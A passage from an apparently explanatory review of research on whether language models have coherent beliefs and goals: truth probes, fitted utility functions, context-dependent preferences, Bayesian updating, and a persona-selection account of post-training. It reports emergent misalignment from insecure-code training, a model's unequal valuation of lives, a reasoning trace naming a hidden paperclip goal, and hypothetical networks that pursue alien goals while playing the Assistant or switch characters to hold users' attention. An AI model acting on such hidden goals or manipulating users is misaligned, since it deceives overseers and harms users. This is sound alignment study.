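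The researchers trained probes only on text with Alice's name, then applied them to text with Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still indicated the correct answer, even though the model gave Bob's wrong answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between following Bob's errors and reading the truth in Alice's texts. Results were less predictable in the last layers. This is consistent with the network computing the facts first and adjusting its answer to the speaker later.

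The addition task makes this look easier than it is, because the name comes after the sum. The network has to process the sum before it reaches the name, and it needs the correct total to identify Bob's error. In a better test, the models judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. The name came first, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not". The probe recovered 86% of the difference even when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. So the models were still working out the relationship between the sentences when Bob's answer didn't require it. But fine-tuning had also trained them to give Alice's correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary web text would have the same effect.

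Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar order of events without training a model to imitate two speakers. They gave models examples with either correct or incorrect answers and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. The predictions from the two kinds of examples were similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply. Parts of the later layers were copying the false answers from the examples, and disabling those parts reduced the errors.

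Ying and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected answers changed to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Post-training therefore made the truth signal less uniform across these situations, which counts against the idea that post-training creates the shared signal.

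However, prediction training doesn't steadily strengthen a model's use of truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested base versions of OLMo 3 saved at many points during training. They showed each version claims that were obviously true or false, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between judging what was true and judging what merely sounded true, even while their scores on standard tests were stable. The test covered only the models' answers, not their activations, so a model that failed may still have represented the truth internally.

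## Measured preferences, and what later training does to them

In these studies, a preference means only a tendency to choose one thing over another. Researchers can check a model's beliefs against the facts, but they can only check whether its preferences are consistent with each other. They ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for a single ranking that explains its choices. A ranking that held in every context would be evidence against the claim that predicting many authors' text does not unify a model's goals.

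### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured models' preferences among 500 briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model may favour one position, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

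They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives outcome number $i$ an average utility $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ that allows for inconsistent answers. When the choice is between outcomes 1 and 2, the fitted probability of choosing outcome 1 is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it usually chose the third over the first, no set of utilities would fit all three results. The researchers measured the fit by checking how well the utilities predicted choices they had held back.

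### Preferences that grow more coherent with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately and preference cycles were rarer. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Other results also suggest organised preferences. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. This was true even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities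 from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim about goals, but pooled preferences can be coherent too. As the three-author example showed, a cycle of three options needs a step that at least a third of the authors reject. Most sets of three from a varied list involve no such disagreement, since few people would, for example, choose a nuclear war over a pet parrot. A model that predicted the most common human choice would therefore have few cycles, and a better predictor would probably have fewer. In the bit-counting example, a goal that all authors shared took as few bits to store as a public fact.

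More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data cause this convergence. If so, learning to predict text pushes models towards a particular set of values. But developers also post-train their models in similar ways, and the study doesn't separate the effects of pretraining data and post-training.

Preferences that few authors share are a better test of whether a model has unified goals. For example, the fitted utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, implied that it would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a model's goals were unified, trade-offs like this should stay the same whatever it is writing.

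### The same choices in five contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made each choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog (video diary) script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

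One experiment used 50 outcomes from the earlier study. The broad ranking stayed the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two. Trhlik and colleagues were not surprised, because models generally rank saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt.

Finer distinctions were less stable. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The monetary value of a human life nearly doubled. Ratios can exaggerate such changes because they become unstable when either utility is close to zero, but changes in rank don't have this problem.

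Some of the changes affected questions that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling temperature.

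The country experiment also gives a rough comparison of beliefs and preferences. Two traits were factual (life expectancy and how democratic the country is), and four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes". The average gap in rank between Global North and Global South countries moved by 0.4 places between contexts on the factual traits and by 1.9 places on the matters of taste. For individual countries, 51% of the factual rankings differed significantly between at least two contexts, compared with 89% of the rankings by taste. Context affected judgments of fact less, as expected if the claim is true, but it still affected many of them.

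Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Combined with the earlier result, this suggests that as models improve, their preferences may become more coherent within a context without becoming more stable across contexts. A good predictor of many authors should behave this way. But, as Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments can't show whether a new context changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected.

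### Outcomes that differ by degree

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to improved versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to the original A, it should also prefer the improved A to B.

Ajayi and colleagues built 100 ladders from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, each with seven steps from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder could run from a drug that slightly slows a disease to one that cures it. They kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover. The tested models compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the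 outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The medium-sized GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, so coherence did not simply grow with scale. Reasoning before the answer helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's score. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures were not due to confusion about the ladders. A model could prefer the fifth step to the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often than the fifth against the same outside statement.

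The test was strict, since a drop of one choice out of 20 at any step was enough to fail. On a looser measure of how closely each curve matched a steadily rising one, the average score was 0.93 out of 1. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always rejects or always accepts a statement produces a flat curve and passes without responding to the improvement. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat and whose choices showed a significant trend in only 58% of cases with reasoning on.

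Coherence also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text. This would fit the account that prediction unifies whatever authors agree about, including both facts and values.

### Tasks that the model has to do

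In the studies described so far, the models only had to say what they preferred. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. The options included Quora-style questions and professional tasks from 44 occupations.

On the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, replicating a finding by Mazeika and colleagues. The correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Some models strongly favoured an option because it was listed first or second, which produces cycles by itself. Without the six worst cases, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On the professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

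Different models also had similar preferences, with a median correlation of 0.79 between their rankings of question types. Nearly all of them preferred "leisure" questions, which were meant to bring out the kind of text the models wrote when given free time. Most of that text was contemplative, on themes such as memory and silence. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

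Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers want models to do tedious work. The preferences could come from pretraining, because people who write about tedious work rarely enjoy it, or they could be side effects of post-training. The study included no base models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How well beliefs fit together

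Incoherent preferences would support the claim only if beliefs were more coherent. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven post-trained models on patient records from a diabetes data set. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, recorded the probability it gave to diabetes, then revealed the rest and recorded the new probability. They also recorded how probable the model rated the new measurements if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not. By Bayes' rule, these figures determine what the new probability should be. For example, if the model starts at 40% and the new measurements are three times as likely with diabetes, it should end at 67%.

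The models often missed by a wide margin. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, which did best, and about 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures weight large errors more heavily. The average gap was up to 30%, according to the paper's abstract. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

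The models also sometimes bet against their own stated beliefs. On open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, no model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time. The bets were more consistent with each other. When the researchers changed what a model should maximise, it still bet on the same side about 85% to 90% of the time.

The diabetes test may exaggerate the incoherence. Models could answer only "T" or "F", and the researchers took the probabilities of those two tokens as each model's belief. A model that considered diabetes 60% likely could reasonably put nearly all its probability on "T", because that is the better classification.

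Newer models do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that in its tests, modern reasoning models update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, though probabilities collected in separate conversations often contradicted one another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models were much less prone to mismatches such as calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a favourable bet on it.

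Belief updating also improves with size in base models. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested five families of base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. The correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule requires rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested. All the models changed their probabilities by less than the rule requires.

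The paper's example shows how hard it is to separate the claim about beliefs from the claim about goals. A speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the model predicts whether the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The model is updating its beliefs about a person's tastes, so the test measures both how well it infers who is writing and how well it reasons about the world.

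On these tests, beliefs and preferences look more alike than the claim suggests. Both tend to be more consistent in more capable models, although the ladder test is an exception for preferences. But the tests are not equally hard. A model can avoid preference cycles by ranking outcomes consistently, while Bayes' rule also requires its probabilities to match numerically.

### Preferences before and after post-training

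Nearly all the models in the preference studies were post-trained, so their coherence could come from that training and not from prediction. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at four stages of training. The base version had learned only to predict text. Its developers then trained it on example responses, next on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning.

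The experiment resembles tests of whether an animal returns to a place where it had a good experience. Berg and Kaiser first found a direction in the model's activations that separated passages about positive states, such as contentment, from passages about negative ones, such as dread. The model then visited two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. During visits to one zone, the researchers pushed the activations towards either the positive or the negative end of that direction. They then stopped pushing and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

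The push changed the words the model wrote, which were still in its context and could affect this choice. The push could also affect the choice through the cache, where the network stores its internal computations on earlier tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers had the model process the same text again without the push and compared the two choices.

In the final version of OLMo, both the words and the hidden trace affected which zone the model chose. A more positive push in a zone made the model more likely to choose it. To compare training stages, the researchers gave all four versions the same transcripts, written by the final one. Both effects were small in the base model, grew somewhat after training on example responses, and nearly reached full strength after DPO. The direction hardly changed between stages, so the base model already distinguished good states from bad ones,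 but its choices barely depended on the difference.

We would expect this result if prediction taught the model about good and bad experiences without giving it a tendency to seek the good ones. An important weakness of the evidence is that the base model may not have treated the last message as a real choice, perhaps because it had never trained on that kind of dialogue. A base model that read the transcript as a story should predict that the narrator would return to the more pleasant zone, yet the words alone also had little effect. The comparison also covers only one line of models.

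Even after post-training, the effect may not reflect the model's own goals. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, pushing the activations during her visits changed the model's choice about as much as pushing them during the model's own visits. In one experiment, it also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The network seems to represent a place as good or bad for anyone, which is closer to shared knowledge about value than to its own preferences.

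Ajayi and colleagues found a large gap between the base and post-trained versions of GLM-4.5, but it probably owes more to the scoring than to a difference in coherence. Only 10.1% of the base model's curves never fell, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained model with reasoning off. They scored the base model from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. They scored the post-trained model from 20 choices at each step, which allowed many ties. On the looser measure, the base model scored 0.964 and the post-trained model 0.957.

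The coin-flip test is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its preferred task, but its base model typically did not. That result and the OLMo experiment both suggest that much of the dependence of choices on preferences comes from post-training.

Developers also increasingly train for coherence. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that reward a model for behaving the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details, and others that give it a stable character. It cites the OLMo result as the most direct evidence of how such preferences develop. As these methods spread, coherent preferences in an assistant will be weaker evidence of what prediction alone would have produced.

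### How post-training could select a character

The persona selection model could explain these differences. Under this account, post-training picks out the Assistant from the characters a base model has learned. Marks and colleagues describe each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training a network to give a certain response shifts it towards the kinds of character who would give that response.

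Suppose the network gives a weight of 90% to a careful assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Their chances of writing insecure code without being asked are 1%, 20% and 80%. After one example of such code in the training data, Bayes' rule gives the malicious assistant a weight of 23%. After a second, independent example, its weight is 63%, so training on a narrow habit has made a broadly harmful character the most likely one.

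This could explain the emergent misalignment described earlier. It also explains why the effect disappears when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. All three characters might then comply equally often, so the example would no longer be evidence of malice, and their weights would stay the same. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, in which post-training only reweights characters, is probably too strong.

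Some of their evidence comes from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In other experiments, researchers found an "Assistant axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. These results support the idea that post-training reuses characters learned from text. But reused features may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

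Models' behaviour also suggests that patterns from pretraining persist after later training. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, and post-training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

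Other behaviour fits the account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the network may have combined two incompatible expectations about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says no to trick questions. If so, even a model trained to play one character can produce the kind of contradiction that comes from pooling several authors.

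The persona selection model makes the results of Mazeika and colleagues compatible with the claim about goals. Prediction could supply many sets of goals, and post-training could make one of them dominant. The Assistant's choices would then contain few cycles because they would come mostly from one set of goals, as a consistent author's choices do. A model could also shift towards a somewhat different character when it writes a Reddit post, as the experiments on context suggest. However, none of these studies compared the same utilities in base and post-trained versions of a model, so they do not show that the preferences arose this way.

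### Whether anything besides the character has goals

If the Assistant is the only source of goals in an AI assistant, understanding that character should be enough to predict what the system will try to do. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it is the only source. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals.

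They also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, the network could learn to change characters until it found one that kept the user talking. The system as a whole would then pursue attention even if none of the characters cared about it.

We might expect the Assistant to be the main source of goals, partly because reusing a character is easier than learning a new kind of goal-directed behaviour. A base model can already represent people with many different aims, and most post-training uses conversations whose answers a helpful person could plausibly have written. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to draw on. Networks that started from random parameters learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human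 examples. Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't come from a character, although they did not notice the persona account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

The evidence from text outside conversations is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook. A base model might do the same, and this is evidence against the network having goals it pursues everywhere. But the coin-flip result also came from text that was not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise changed the subject every time it received the opening of a document with instructions for making anthrax. A filter on dangerous content could explain the anthrax result without a hidden goal, but it would not explain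 the coin-flip result so easily.

### Changing what the model reads about AI

If post-training selects a character from those the base model has learned, the pretraining text should influence which character it selects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by changing how AI systems behaved in that text. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, assistants behaved worse after post-training when the text contained more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour, and better when it contained more descriptions of good behaviour.

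The result shows that an assistant's goals don't come from post-training alone. Learning to predict text can make some characters more likely than others, much as the coding example recorded how common each goal was. This doesn't mean the base model had adopted one of those goals. A model trained on more stories about harmful AI may simply learn that AI characters in text are often harmful, and post-training would then start from a worse set of likely assistants.

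Post-training doesn't always give the selected character the same traits in every context. Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The training may teach particular responses without changing the underlying character. Or the network may still hold several versions of the Assistant, so that training on one kind of conversation changes only the version that appears there.
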